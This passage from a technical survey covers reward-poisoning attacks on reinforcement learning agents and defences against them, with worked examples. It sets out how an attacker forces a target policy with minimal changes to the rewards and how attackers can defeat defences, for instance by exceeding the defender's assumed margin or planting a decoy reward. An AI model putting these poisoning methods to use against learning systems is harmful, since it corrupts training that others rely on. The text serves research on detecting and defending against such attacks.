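Only the Euclidean solution is unique. An attacker minimizing the sum of changes could also set the three rewards to 9, 10 and 9, for the same total of 8. For an attacker minimizing the largest change, any poisoned reward from 5 to 6 is equally good for $a_7$. A defender who sees the poisoned rewards can therefore draw different conclusions depending on which measure the attacker minimized.

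When there are several states, the return of an action also depends on where it leads, so the attacker may change later rewards as well. Write $\pi_\dagger^{s,a}$ for the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and otherwise follows the target. For the Euclidean cost, the solution always has the form

$$\hat R = R+\sum_{s,\,a\neq\pi_\dagger(s)}\lambda_{s,a}\,\big(\psi^{\pi_\dagger}-\psi^{\pi_\dagger^{s,a}}\big),\qquad \lambda_{s,a}\ge 0,$$

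where $\lambda_{s,a}$ is zero unless the target beats that neighbour by exactly $\epsilon$. Each term raises the rewards that the target collects more often than the neighbour and lowers those that it collects less often. In the seven-action example, the weights are 3 for $a_1$ and 2 for $a_7$, which raises $a_4$ by 5.

Once the original hallway robot is in the kitchen, it can only stay there, so its only alternative to waiting is to move. The true return is 0.2 for waiting and 0.9 for moving. To make waiting return 0.1 more than moving, the smallest attack raises the reward for waiting from 0.2 to 0.64, lowers the reward for staying in the kitchen from 1 to 0.60, and lowers the reward for the move itself from 0 to −0.04. The kitchen reward falls nine times as much as the move reward because a robot that moves spends 0.9 of its discounted time in the kitchen and 0.1 on the move. Under the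 poisoned reward, waiting returns 0.64 and moving returns 0.54.

### Fixed reward tables and online learners

So far, the attacker has altered a table of rewards once, and the agent has planned with the altered table. An online learner has no table at the start and discovers the rewards by acting, so the attacker has to alter them one at a time as they arrive. Because such a learner may never settle on a single policy, Rakhsha and colleagues measure the attacker's success by how rarely the learner departs from the target policy's actions. They measure the size of the attack by the average change to the reward per step.

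The attack that changes a reward table least can be inefficient against an online learner. The Euclidean attack above adds 5 to the reward of $a_4$, and an online attacker would have to make that change at nearly every step of training. It is better to leave the true reward of 3 unchanged and report at most 2 for every other action. The individual changes are larger, up to 8, but the attacker makes them only when the learner tries another action, which a good learner does less and less often.

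Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that when rewards are unbounded, an attacker can force any target policy on any learner whose losses grow at the slowest possible rate. The attacker does this by changing rewards by a total of order $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the length of training. Bounded rewards can prevent this attack. For example, if the target action is worth 0.5 and no reward can be below 0, the attacker cannot make the other actions look worse by 1. With bounded rewards, they recovered the $\sqrt T$ rate by letting the attacker manipulate the agent's actions as well.

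Some attackers have no target policy and only want the agent to do badly. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) presents attacks of this kind that require no knowledge of the learning algorithm or the environment's dynamics. The attacks made several widely used algorithms learn low-performing policies by corrupting the rewards in a small fraction of training steps.

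Theoretical work on untargeted attacks usually gives the attacker a budget, such as a maximum total change or a maximum number of corrupted episodes. Some learning algorithms are built to withstand corruption within an assumed budget, but the budget tells the defender only how much corruption to expect. A defender who assumes a targeted attack that makes the smallest necessary change knows more, because the poisoned reward must then solve the optimisation problem above.

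### Limits on the size of each change

An attacker may be unable to change any single reward by much. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) limits each change to at most $\Delta$ and analyzes when an attacker can still force the target on a Q-learning agent. Q-learning estimates $Q^*(s,a)$, the best discounted sum of rewards available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Changing every reward by up to $\Delta$ shifts these values by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. The attacker can therefore narrow the gap between two values by at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, and cannot force a target action that is further behind than that.

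Zhang and colleagues derive three thresholds. Let $g$ be the largest gap in value, over all states, between the best action and the target action, and let $m$ be the smallest such gap between the best action and the second best.

- If $\Delta<(1-\gamma)m/2$, the agent eventually learns the optimal policy despite the attack.
- If $\Delta<(1-\gamma)g/2$, the attacker cannot keep the agent on the target policy, although the agent may not learn the optimal one either.
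- If $\Delta>(1+\gamma)g/2$, the attacker can force the target policy in all but a finite number of rounds.

In the seven-action example, $m=1$ and $g=7$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the thresholds are 0.05, 0.35 and 6.65, and the results don't determine whether an attack can succeed between 0.35 and 6.65. In this example, though, lowering the reward for $a_1$ and raising the reward for $a_4$ by slightly more than 3.5 each reverses their order, so a fixed attack succeeds far below the third threshold.

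These results suggest that a designer can make poisoning harder by choosing rewards that leave a large gap between the best action and the rest. They cover only whether an attack eventually works, not how long it takes. An attack that makes the same changes throughout training can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states, because the learner may explore very slowly. Zhang and colleagues show that an attacker who watches the learner's estimates and adapts to them can be much faster, if larger changes are possible and the attacker needs the learner to follow the target policy in only a few states.

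### When the environment itself resists attack

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues look for an exact boundary between environments that an attacker can exploit with little reward corruption and those that it cannot. They study linear MDPs, in which each state-action pair has a vector of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The reward at step $h$ of an episode is $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$. Because pairs share features, a learner that sees a reward for one action also learns something about others.

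The learner's regret is the total return it loses during training compared with always following the best policy. A no-regret learner has regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes $T$, so its average loss per episode shrinks to zero. An environment is *attackable* for a given target policy if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that also grows more slowly than $T$. Otherwise, it is *intrinsically robust* for that target.

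The test is a convex program that searches for fake reward parameters $\theta^\dagger_h$:

$$\begin{aligned}\epsilon^*=\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad & Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi_\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a)+\epsilon \quad\text{for all } a\neq\pi_\dagger(s),\\ & \phi(s,\pi_\dagger(s))^\top\theta^\dagger_h=\phi(s,\pi_\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h,\\ & \|\theta^\dagger_h\|_2\le\sqrt d.\end{aligned}$$

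Here $Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a)$ is the fake return from taking action $a$ and then following the target. The first two constraints apply only in states the target policy reaches, which avoids the earlier problem with unreachable states. The second keeps the rewards of the target's own actions at their true values, and the third limits the size of the fake rewards. $\epsilon^*$ is the largest advantage the attacker can give the target's action in every state the target reaches. The environment is attackable if and only if $\epsilon^*$ is positive.

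For example, a service might recommend one of three films: a comedy with features $(1,0)$, a thriller with features $(0,1)$, and a comedy thriller with features $(0.5,0.5)$. Their true rewards are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. An attacker who wants the service to recommend the thriller can leave its reward at 0.3 and report 0 for the comedy and 0.15 for the comedy thriller. These rewards are linear in the features and put the thriller ahead by 0.15, so $\epsilon^*$ is positive and the attack is feasible.

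The attacker changes rewards only when the learner recommends something else, and each such recommendation adds at least 0.15 to the learner's regret under the fake rewards. In general, the learner deviates in at most as many episodes as its regret divided by $\epsilon^*$. If the regret after $T$ episodes is $10\sqrt T$ and $\epsilon^*=0.1$, the learner deviates in at most 10% of the first million episodes and at most 1% of the first 100 million. The attacker makes a limited change to the rewards for each deviation, so the total change also grows more slowly than $T$.

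Now suppose the attacker wants the service to recommend the comedy thriller. To succeed with little corruption, the attacker must let the learner see that film's true reward of 0.6 nearly every time. Under any linear reward, the comedy thriller's value is the average of the comedy's and the thriller's, so at least one of those two must look worth 0.6 or more. The best the attacker can achieve is a three-way tie, with $\epsilon^*=0$. A learner that is optimistic about uncertain options will keep trying the other films, and the attacker has to corrupt the reward each time. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) had already found this kind of robustness in bandits, which are decision problems with only one step.

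Intrinsic robustness is a weaker property than its name suggests. It depends on the target, since the same three films are robust for one target and attackable for another. It also doesn't protect every learner, because an environment counts as robust if even one no-regret learner resists the attack. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove resistance for a version of LSVI-UCB whose regularisation grows during training, which gives a regret bound of order $T^{3/4}$. Robustness also may not stop an attacker who is willing to alter rewards by a total amount that grows in proportion to $T$.

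An MDP with a finite table of rewards is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature. The attacker can then change each reward independently, and only limits on the rewards can prevent an attack. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues replace their third constraint with the limit $\Delta$ on each change and derive $\epsilon^*=2(\Delta-\Delta_3)/(1+\gamma)$, which is positive exactly when $\Delta>\Delta_3$. Here $\Delta_3$ is the third threshold of Zhang and colleagues.

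The match is looser than the formula implies, because the attack behind that threshold may also raise the target's rewards, which the convex program forbids. In the seven-action example, an attacker who cannot change the reward of $a_4$ must lower that of $a_1$ by more than 7, slightly above the threshold of 6.65. Zhang and colleagues limit the size of each change but not the total, so their attacker can change the reward at every step.

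### Experiments on learned representations

Few realistic tasks are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained neural networks to find features that make a task approximately linear, then applied their test. The tasks were standard benchmarks, and the attacker's targets included making a simulated running robot go backwards and making a car climb the wrong hill. Training is partly random, so the test classed some representations of the same task as attackable and others as robust. For each task, they collected 100 of each and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes. The table shows how often the agent's final behaviour matched the test's prediction.

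| Task | Classed as attackable, attack succeeded | Classed as robust, attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 98% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The costs also followed the predictions. Their growth slowed over time in all the attackable cases but did not slow in 92% to 100% of the robust ones.

These are good results for a theory whose assumptions hold only approximately, but they describe the representations more than the tasks. A task classified as both robust and attackable can't simply be called either one. The researchers also offer no guarantee for the original environment.

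The test also needs accurate inputs. In a separate experiment on synthetic linear MDPs, the researchers added noise to the reward parameters. When $\epsilon^*$ was more than 0.1 away from zero, the test was still correct at least 98% of the time at the highest noise level. Closer to zero, accuracy fell from 98% without noise to 60%. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the result, but even a little noise in the features often reversed it. This is a problem in practice, because analysts usually have to estimate the features.

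## Inferring the true reward from a poisoned one

When an attacker changes rewards as little as possible, the poisoned rewards give a defender information about the true ones. In the seven-action example, the poisoned rewards are 8 for $a_4$ and exactly 7 for both $a_1$ and $a_7$. A defender who suspects an attack with a margin of 1 can guess that the attacker lowered $a_1$ and $a_7$ only until they were 1 below $a_4$. Their true rewards may therefore be well above 7, and the true reward of $a_4$ may be well below 8. Banihashem and colleagues use this reasoning to build a defence in which the defender finds every true reward that the attack would have turned into the observed one, then adopts the max-min policy over that set.

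The defender knows the poisoned reward $\hat R$ and the transition probabilities. The defender can work out the target policy from these, because it is the only optimal policy under $\hat R$. Suppose for now that the defender also knows the attack margin $\epsilon$ and that the attacker minimised the Euclidean size of the change to the reward.

### Reversing the attack

Write the difference in occupancy between a neighbour of the target policy and the target itself as

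$$d_{s,a}=\psi^{\pi_\dagger^{s,a}}-\psi^{\pi_\dagger}.$$

The attacker needs $\langle d_{s,a},\hat R\rangle\le-\epsilon$ for every neighbour. These inequalities are linear, so the rewards that satisfy them form a region with flat faces, and the attacker moves the true reward to the nearest point in that region. The defender sees this poisoned reward and must infer which true rewards could have produced it. If the poisoned reward is in the middle of a face, the true reward is somewhere on the line perpendicular to the face at that point. If it is on an edge where two faces meet, the true reward could be anywhere in the wedge between the two perpendiculars.

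The earlier formula for the Euclidean attack gives the same answer once the defender solves it for the true reward. Let $\Theta$ be the set of state-action pairs whose neighbours trail the target by exactly $\epsilon$. Then

$$R=\hat R+\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\,d_{s,a},\qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge 0.$$

The attacker's problem is convex, so the converse also holds. Every reward of this form is plausible, and no other reward is.

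In the seven-action example, the other four rewards (4, 6, 1 and 5 for $a_2$, $a_3$, $a_5$ and $a_6$) trail that of $a_4$ by more than 1, so the defender can conclude that the attacker did not change them. The plausible true rewards are $7+\alpha_1$ for $a_1$, $7+\alpha_7$ for $a_7$ and $8-\alpha_1-\alpha_7$ for $a_4$. The actual attack corresponds to $\alpha_1=3$ and $\alpha_7=2$, but the defender cannot distinguish this pair from any other pair of non-negative numbers. Both could be zero, in which case the reward was never poisoned.

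### The defence as a linear program

Under a plausible reward, a policy with occupancy measure $\psi$ has the return

$$\langle\psi,R\rangle=\langle\psi,\hat R\rangle+\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\,\langle d_{s,a},\psi\rangle.$$

Nothing limits the size of the $\alpha$s. If $\langle d_{s,a},\psi\rangle$ is negative for even one pair in $\Theta$, a large enough $\alpha$ makes the return as low as one likes. If none is negative, the worst case is that every $\alpha$ is zero, and the return is then $\langle\psi,\hat R\rangle$. So the max-min policy solves

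$$\max_{\psi}\ \langle\psi,\hat R\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle d_{s,a},\psi\rangle\ge 0\ \text{ for all }(s,a)\in\Theta,$$

together with the Bellman flow constraints. This is an ordinary linear program. The new constraints require the policy's occupancy measure to be aligned with each direction in which the true reward might lie.

The program also guarantees that the defence policy's true return is at least its return under the poisoned rewards, which the defender can compute. No policy can guarantee more than the program's optimum, because a misaligned policy's true return can be arbitrarily low, and any other policy's true return could equal its return under $\hat R$, which is itself a plausible reward. A solution always exists when each state has at least two actions, because some policy then never takes the target's actions. That policy has no occupancy in common with the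 target, so $\langle d_{s,a},\psi\rangle$ cannot be negative.

With a single state, the constraints require the agent to play $a_1$ and $a_7$ at least as often as $a_4$. Since $a_4$ has the highest poisoned reward, the program gives it as much probability as the constraints allow, so each of the three actions gets a probability of one third. The return under the poisoned rewards is $(7+8+7)/3=22/3$, or about 7.33, and the true return is the same, $(10+3+9)/3=22/3$. Without a defence, the agent would earn a true reward of 3, while the best action earns 10.

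The hallway robot shows what happens when actions lead to different states. Under its poisoned rewards, moving trails waiting by exactly the margin of 0.1. With entries for waiting, moving and staying in the kitchen, the difference in occupancy is $d=(-1,0.1,0.9)$. If the robot spends a share $w$ of its discounted time waiting, the alignment constraint is

$$-w+0.82(1-w)\ge 0,$$

which limits $w$ to about 0.45. The robot achieves this by waiting with probability 0.89 at each step in the hallway. Its true return is 0.58, compared with 0.2 if it trusts the poisoned rewards and 0.9 at best.

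### How much the defence recovers

A guaranteed return says little about how far the agent falls short of the best policy, since the poisoned returns may themselves be low. In the 2021 version of their paper, Banihashem and colleagues compare this shortfall with and without the defence. Let $\Delta_\dagger$ be the target policy's shortfall under the true reward and $\Delta_D$ the defence policy's. If actions affect only the reward and not the next state, then

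$$\Delta_D\le\max\Big\{|S|\,\epsilon,\ \ \tfrac12\Delta_\dagger+\big(|S|-\tfrac12\big)\epsilon\Big\}.$$

So when the margin is small, the defence removes about half the damage from a severe attack. In the seven-action example, the bound is 4 and the actual shortfall drops from 7 to 2.67.

To see where the half comes from, suppose the attacker had needed to lower only $a_1$, by some amount $\alpha$. The true rewards would be $7+\alpha$ for $a_1$ and $8-\alpha$ for $a_4$, so the undefended agent would fall short by $2\alpha-1$. The defended agent earns 22/3 whatever $\alpha$ is, so it falls short by $\alpha-1/3$. The researchers also construct a problem in which no defence can do much better than half.

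When actions affect the next state, the factor of one half rises towards 1 as that effect grows, and the bound applies only while the effect is very small. Changing the target's action in one state must not change the share of time spent in any state by more than $\mu_{\min}^2$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest share that any policy spends in any state. With 18 states, $\mu_{\min}$ is at most 1/18, so the change can be at most 0.3 percentage points, a condition that few interesting problems meet.

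This condition is sufficient, but some condition is necessary. If the target policy is better aligned with one of the directions $d_{s,a}$ than the defence policy is, then the defence can do arbitrarily worse than the target under some plausible true reward. This can happen when departing from the target in one state makes the agent return more often to states that the target already visits often. The guarantee on the defence's return still holds in such cases, but an agent that trusted the poisoned reward would have done better.

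The choice of criterion also affects the true return. The max-min policy still gives $a_4$ a third of the probability, because $a_4$ is the best action if no attack took place. An even mixture of $a_1$ and $a_7$ would guarantee only 7 but earn a true return of 9.5. Compared with this mixture, the max-min policy raises the guarantee by 0.33 but lowers the true return by 2.17.

Minimax regret does not help without further information. If the true reward of $a_1$ could be arbitrarily high, only always playing $a_1$ keeps the regret finite. The same is true of $a_7$, so no policy keeps the regret finite in both cases. If the defender knows that no reward can exceed 10, however, each $\alpha$ is at most 3, and the minimax-regret policy is the even mixture of $a_1$ and $a_7$, with a maximum regret of 1.5. The same cap leaves the max-min policy unchanged. Banihashem and colleagues suggest both prior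 knowledge about rewards and other objectives as directions for future work, and in this example combining the two helps much more than using either alone.

### What the defender must know about the attack's cost

All of this depends on knowing what the attacker minimised. If the cost could be anything, it could be constant, in which case every change is equally cheap and every reward function is a plausible starting point. Between that extreme and a known Euclidean cost, the guarantees vary:

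| What the defender knows about the cost | Guarantee on the true return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Some $p$-norm with finite $p$, but not which | At least the best poisoned return among policies that avoid the target's actions |
| Sum of changes ($p=1$) | At least the defence policy's poisoned return |
| Euclidean ($p=2$) | At least the defence policy's poisoned return |
| Largest change ($p=\infty$) | None for some poisoned rewards |

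The second row holds because an attacker with a finite $p$ never raises the reward of an action outside the target policy, which would enlarge the attack and make the target look worse by comparison. The poisoned rewards of those actions are therefore at or below their true values. The defender can exclude the target's action in every state, plan with the remaining actions, and earn at least the computed return. In the seven-action example, this rule picks $a_1$ or $a_7$ and guarantees 7. A better guarantee may exist, but finding the best one is NP-hard when $p$ is unknown.

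When the attacker minimises the sum of changes, the defender bans state-action pairs whose true reward could be arbitrarily far below the observed one and plans with the rest. Under one such attack on the seven actions, the observed rewards are 10 for $a_1$, 11 for $a_4$ and 9 for $a_7$. The defender bans only $a_4$, so the agent plays $a_1$ and earns 10, the best possible reward.

An attacker who minimises the largest change to any reward can hide much more. Banihashem and colleagues give an example with four actions, a margin of 1 and poisoned rewards of $(1,0,0,0)$, where the first action is the target. For any $x\ge 0$, the true rewards could have been $(1-x,\,x,\,-x,\,-x)$. To give the first action a margin of 1 over the second, the attacker must change at least one of their rewards by at least $x$, and changing the other rewards by $x$ as well does not increase the largest change. If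 the policy plays the first action with probability $p_1$ and the second with probability $p_2$, its true return is $p_1+x(2p_2-1)$, which falls without limit as $x$ grows unless $p_2$ is at least one half. But the second, third and fourth actions have the same poisoned reward, and any of them could have the true reward $x$, so a policy would have to play each of the three at least half the time to keep its worst-case return bounded, which is impossible.

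A defence that assumes the wrong norm can do worse than one with no guarantee. Suppose the attacker minimises the sum of changes and reports 10, 11 and 9, but the defender assumes a Euclidean attack. Only $a_1$ trails $a_4$ by exactly 1, so the defence plays these two actions equally and computes a guaranteed return of 10.5, but it earns 6.5. The cruder rule of avoiding the target's actions would have picked $a_1$ and earned 10, so a defender who is unsure of the norm has a good reason to prefer the cruder rule.

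### When the margin is unknown

A defender usually won't know the attack margin either, but can often infer it from the poisoned rewards. If a Euclidean attacker changed anything, at least one neighbour trails the target by exactly the margin, and none trails by less. The smallest gap, which Banihashem and colleagues write as $\hat\epsilon$, is then the margin. The defender cannot tell from the rewards whether an attack took place, because clean rewards also have a smallest gap.

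The researchers handle this with an upper limit $\epsilon_D$ on the margins the defender considers possible. The defence solves the same linear program with the margin set to $\min\{\epsilon_D,\hat\epsilon\}$, which leads to three cases:

- If an attack took place and $\epsilon_D$ is at least as large as its margin, the defence is identical to the one for a known margin. Choosing an even larger limit makes no difference.
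- If an attack took place with a margin above $\epsilon_D$, no gap is small enough to look suspicious. The defender concludes that the reward is clean and adopts the target policy, exactly as the attacker wanted.
- If the reward is clean but $\epsilon_D$ is at least $\hat\epsilon$, the defender sees an attack that never happened and usually gives up some return to guard against it.

The last error often loses little reward. With clean rewards of 10 for $a_1$ and 9 for $a_7$, a defender with $\epsilon_D=2$ plays the two equally often and earns 9.5 instead of 10. With one state, the loss is always below the smallest gap. With more states, the losses can add up, to at most $|S|$ times the smallest gap if actions don't affect the next state. Trusting a poisoned reward loses 7 in the same example, so a defender who thinks an attack is at all likely should set the limit high.

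The pattern of gaps may also help distinguish the two situations, although the theorems don't use it. An attack often leaves several neighbours exactly tied at the smallest gap, as it did with $a_1$ and $a_7$. Exact ties would be very unlikely in clean rewards estimated from data. But a hand-written reward with many equal entries could easily produce them, and an attack that needs to hold back only one neighbour leaves no tie.

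### Experiments

Banihashem and colleagues tested the defence on three small problems in which each move fails 10% of the time and sends the agent to a random state. The first is a chain of four states where the agent can go left or right. The two middle states have a true reward of 0.5, the left end has −2.5, and the right end has −0.5. Under the best policy, the agent goes back and forth between the two middle states, but the attacker wants it to keep going right. The attack margin was 0.1, the defender's limit was 0.2, and the discount factor was 0.99.

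| Policy in the chain | True return | Return under poisoned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Target (no defence) | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Defence | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The defence recovers about 59% of the loss caused by the attack. Its policy differs from the target policy only in the third state, where it goes left with probability 0.94. It still goes right at the right end, so the agent can get stuck there.

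The second problem is a navigation task with nine states and two actions, where the optimal return is 0.45 and the target's is −0.26. The third is a grid world with 18 states, in which the attacker wants the agent to take a route through cells with a reward of −10. The optimal return there is −0.70 and the target's is −1.75. The researchers varied the attack margin and the defender's limit from 0.1 to 0.9. In both problems, the defence earned much more than the target whenever the limit was at least as high as the margin, and earned the same as the target otherwise.

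Underestimating the margin also produces a misleadingly good forecast, because the defender then computes the target's return under rewards that the attacker has altered to make the target look good. A larger margin makes the target look even better. In both problems, the computed return was higher when the defence failed than when it worked.

Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) ran similar tests in a follow-up, *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*. They describe the defended policy as close to optimal in the grid world and, for almost all combinations of parameters, in the navigation task. The policy was further from optimal with the seven actions, as the arithmetic above suggests.

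Real rewards are noisy, so a defence that relies on finding exact gaps could be fragile. Banihashem and colleagues therefore added random noise to every reward, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, and averaged 100 runs at each noise level. One test added the noise to the attacker's copy of the true reward, to model an attacker with imperfect information. The other added it to the poisoned reward before it reached the defender. The defended agent outperformed the undefended one in both tests, but noise added after the attack did more harm.

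The seven actions show why. If noise changes the poisoned reward of $a_7$ from 7 to 6.9, $a_7$ trails $a_4$ by 1.1 instead of 1. The defender misses $a_7$, plays only $a_1$ and $a_4$, and earns 6.5 instead of 7.33. The guarantee also fails, because 6.5 is below the computed return of 7.5. The researchers tried treating gaps within 0.1 of each other as equal, instead of within 0.0001. This helped when there was noise, but could lower the return when there was none, because the defender guarded against changes the attacker hadn't made. They had no systematic way to choose the tolerance.

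### Attackers who anticipate the defence

An attacker who knows the defender's limit can exceed it, sometimes with only a slightly larger change to the rewards. Against the seven actions, a Euclidean attack with margin 1 changes the rewards by 6.16, and raising the margin to just over 2 increases this to about 6.98. That 13% increase defeats a defender who set $\epsilon_D=2$, and the agent earns 3 again.

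Nika and colleagues study this as a repeated game. Each round has a new true reward. The attacker chooses a margin and poisons the reward, and the defender chooses a defence parameter and computes a policy. The defender then learns the policy's true return, and both sides adjust. The defender's regret is the total true return it loses compared with the best single parameter in hindsight. Their first algorithm treats each parameter as an arm of a bandit problem and uses Exp3, a standard method for bandits whose rewards an adversary may choose. With $D$ parameters, its regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{TD\ln D}$, and no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt T$ growth when an adversary picks the true rewards.

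The second algorithm assumes that the true rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that the defender sees the whole true reward and the attacker's strategy after each round. Its regret then grows only logarithmically if the attacker never changes the margin, and roughly as $T^{1/4}$ if the attacker adapts using Hedge, a common algorithm for learning in repeated games.

They also prove that reversing the attack has a benefit. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to $T$ for defenders who ignore the poisoned reward and learn only from past true rewards, and for those who use the poisoned reward without knowing how the attacker computes it. Searching directly for a good policy is also slow. The navigation task has 512 deterministic policies and the grid world has almost 69 billion, while the defender in the experiments had only 20 parameters to choose from. Over 10,000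 rounds in each environment, the loss per round shrank with the Exp3 defence, but not with a fixed parameter of 0.5 or with no defence.

Nika and colleagues report that overestimating the margin lowered returns in the navigation task, even though Banihashem and colleagues proved that any sufficiently high limit gives the same policy once an attacker has changed the reward. This is probably because the later defence treats its parameter as the exact margin, not as an upper limit. A defender using an upper limit may therefore be able to infer immediately from the poisoned reward much of what the later defence learns over many rounds.

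The repeated game also assumes that the defender reliably learns the true return after every round, which victims of poisoning rarely do. This feedback gives the defender clean but limited information about the true reward. The assumption is realistic for a shop that counts its sales at the end of each week, but not for an agent that gets all its evidence through the poisoned channel.

In this game, the attacker can choose any margin but must achieve it with the smallest possible change. An attacker willing to make a larger change could plant a decoy. Suppose the attacker makes the usual changes to the seven actions and also raises $a_5$ from its true reward of 1 to 7.5. Now $a_5$ trails $a_4$ by 0.5, the smallest gap, so the defence mistakes it for an action whose reward the attacker has lowered. The agent plays $a_4$ and $a_5$ equally and earns 2, less than the 3 it would earn without any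 defence. The size of the attacker's change rises from 6.16 to 8.96. Avoiding the target's actions is no safer here, since the agent would then always play $a_5$ and earn 1.

Other departures from the assumed attack are harmless. For example, the attack suited to an online learner gives $a_4$ a poisoned reward of 3 and every other action at most 2. Five actions then have poisoned rewards exactly 1 below that of $a_4$, and the Euclidean defence plays these five and $a_4$ with equal probability, for a true return of 6.17. The computed guarantee is only 2.17, but it is valid because no poisoned reward is higher than the true one.

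The defence also needs accurate transition probabilities to compute the occupancy measures of the target and all its neighbours. Errors in these probabilities would change the gaps and the directions $d_{s,a}$, so they could cause the same problems as noise in the rewards. The defence is also harder to apply to large problems, because a neural network that estimates rewards and values provides no table of exact gaps. Banihashem and colleagues expect the general max-min formulation to carry over, but leave the attack and the defence in such settings to future work.

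Little later work has pursued this. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, reviewing research on reward poisoning in 2026, cite three works as defences, including the two described here. Their own attack can work from estimated transition probabilities, but they don't propose a matching defence. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) covers agents that learn from a record of their recent interactions, but it assumes an attacker who corrupts a fixed fraction of the rewards and has no target policy. Because this attacker isn't making the smallest change that forces a particular policy, the defender has no optimisation problem to reverse.

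## Treating the designer's reward as evidence about the intended one

The way a well-meaning designer arrived at a reward is evidence about the intended one, even though there is no attack to reverse. Designers usually try a reward in some environment, watch what the agent does, and adjust the reward until the behaviour is acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base *inverse reward design* on this habit. They treat the designer's reward, or proxy, as evidence about the true reward only in the environments the designer had in mind.

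In the lava example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her training map has no lava, and her proxy reward penalises only grass.

### From a proxy to a posterior

The method assumes that rewards are linear in known features. A trajectory $\xi$ (a sequence of states and actions) earns $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ might count the steps on each type of terrain and $w$ gives the reward per step. Write $\tilde w$ for the proxy's weights and $\phi(\tilde w)$ for the average feature counts when an agent pursues that proxy on the training map. If the true weights are $w$, this behaviour is really worth $w^\top\phi(\tilde w)$. The observation model says that designers tend to choose proxies whose behaviour is worth more:

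$$P(\tilde w\mid w)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w^\top\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\int \exp\big(\beta\,w^\top\phi(w')\big)\,dw'.$$

The parameter $\beta$ describes the designer's skill. At zero the designer picks a proxy at random, and at high values almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, which is a probability for each candidate true reward after seeing the proxy:

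$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w^\top\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

The normalising constant $Z(w)$ measures how well the designer could have done with other proxies. For example, suppose the robot can reach the target in training by taking four steps on dirt or two on grass. Each dirt step has a reward of $-1$, each grass step either $-1$ or $-3$, and each lava step either $-10$ or $+10$. This gives four candidate reward functions, all equally likely at first. With $\beta=1$, the designer picks one of these four as the proxy, and it sends the robot along the dirt route.

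| Grass cost | Lava reward | True return, dirt route | True return, grass route | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −10 | −4 | −6 | 0.44 |
| 3 | +10 | −4 | −6 | 0.44 |
| 1 | −10 | −4 | −2 | 0.06 |
| 1 | +10 | −4 | −2 | 0.06 |

The dirt route is worth −4 under every candidate, so the numerator is constant and all the evidence comes from $Z(w)$. If the grass penalty is 1, the designer passed up a proxy that would have earned −2, which a competent designer would rarely do. The probability that the grass penalty is 3 therefore rises from 50% to 88%. The odds on lava stay even, whatever lava weight the designer wrote down.

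With continuous weights, $Z(w)$ is an integral that requires solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies, plus the candidate $w$ itself. The other integrates over trajectories instead of proxies:

$$Z(w)\approx\Big(\int \exp\big(w^\top\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi\Big)^{\beta}.$$

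This approximation turns the problem into a standard form of learning from demonstrations. The robot computes how it would behave under the proxy on the training map, treats that behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations from the designer, and infers a reward from them. On the two-route map, this gives the same posterior as the exact formula. The two can differ elsewhere, because the exact constant gives more weight to behaviours that many proxies produce, while the approximation also counts trajectories that no proxy would make optimal.

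### Planning when the reward is uncertain

On a new map, the robot can cross one lava cell and two dirt cells or take a detour across five dirt cells. The detour returns −5. Crossing the lava returns −12 if lava is bad and 8 if lava is good.

The simplest approach is to maximise the expected return. Because returns are linear in the reward, this is the same as planning with the average reward, which is 0 for lava here. The robot expects a return of −2 from crossing and walks into the lava, as it would have done without computing the uncertainty.

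*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar example in which one tile's reward is unknown, with a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. Planning with the mean reward, the agent values the shortcut through the tile at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2, so it takes the shortcut. When it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value drops to 2.7 and the agent takes the detour.

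Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of rewards from the posterior and use the max-min policy over that set. This policy avoids the lava, but it also avoids anything good that the designer never mentioned. If lava is really worth 10, going around it loses 13, and they note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason.

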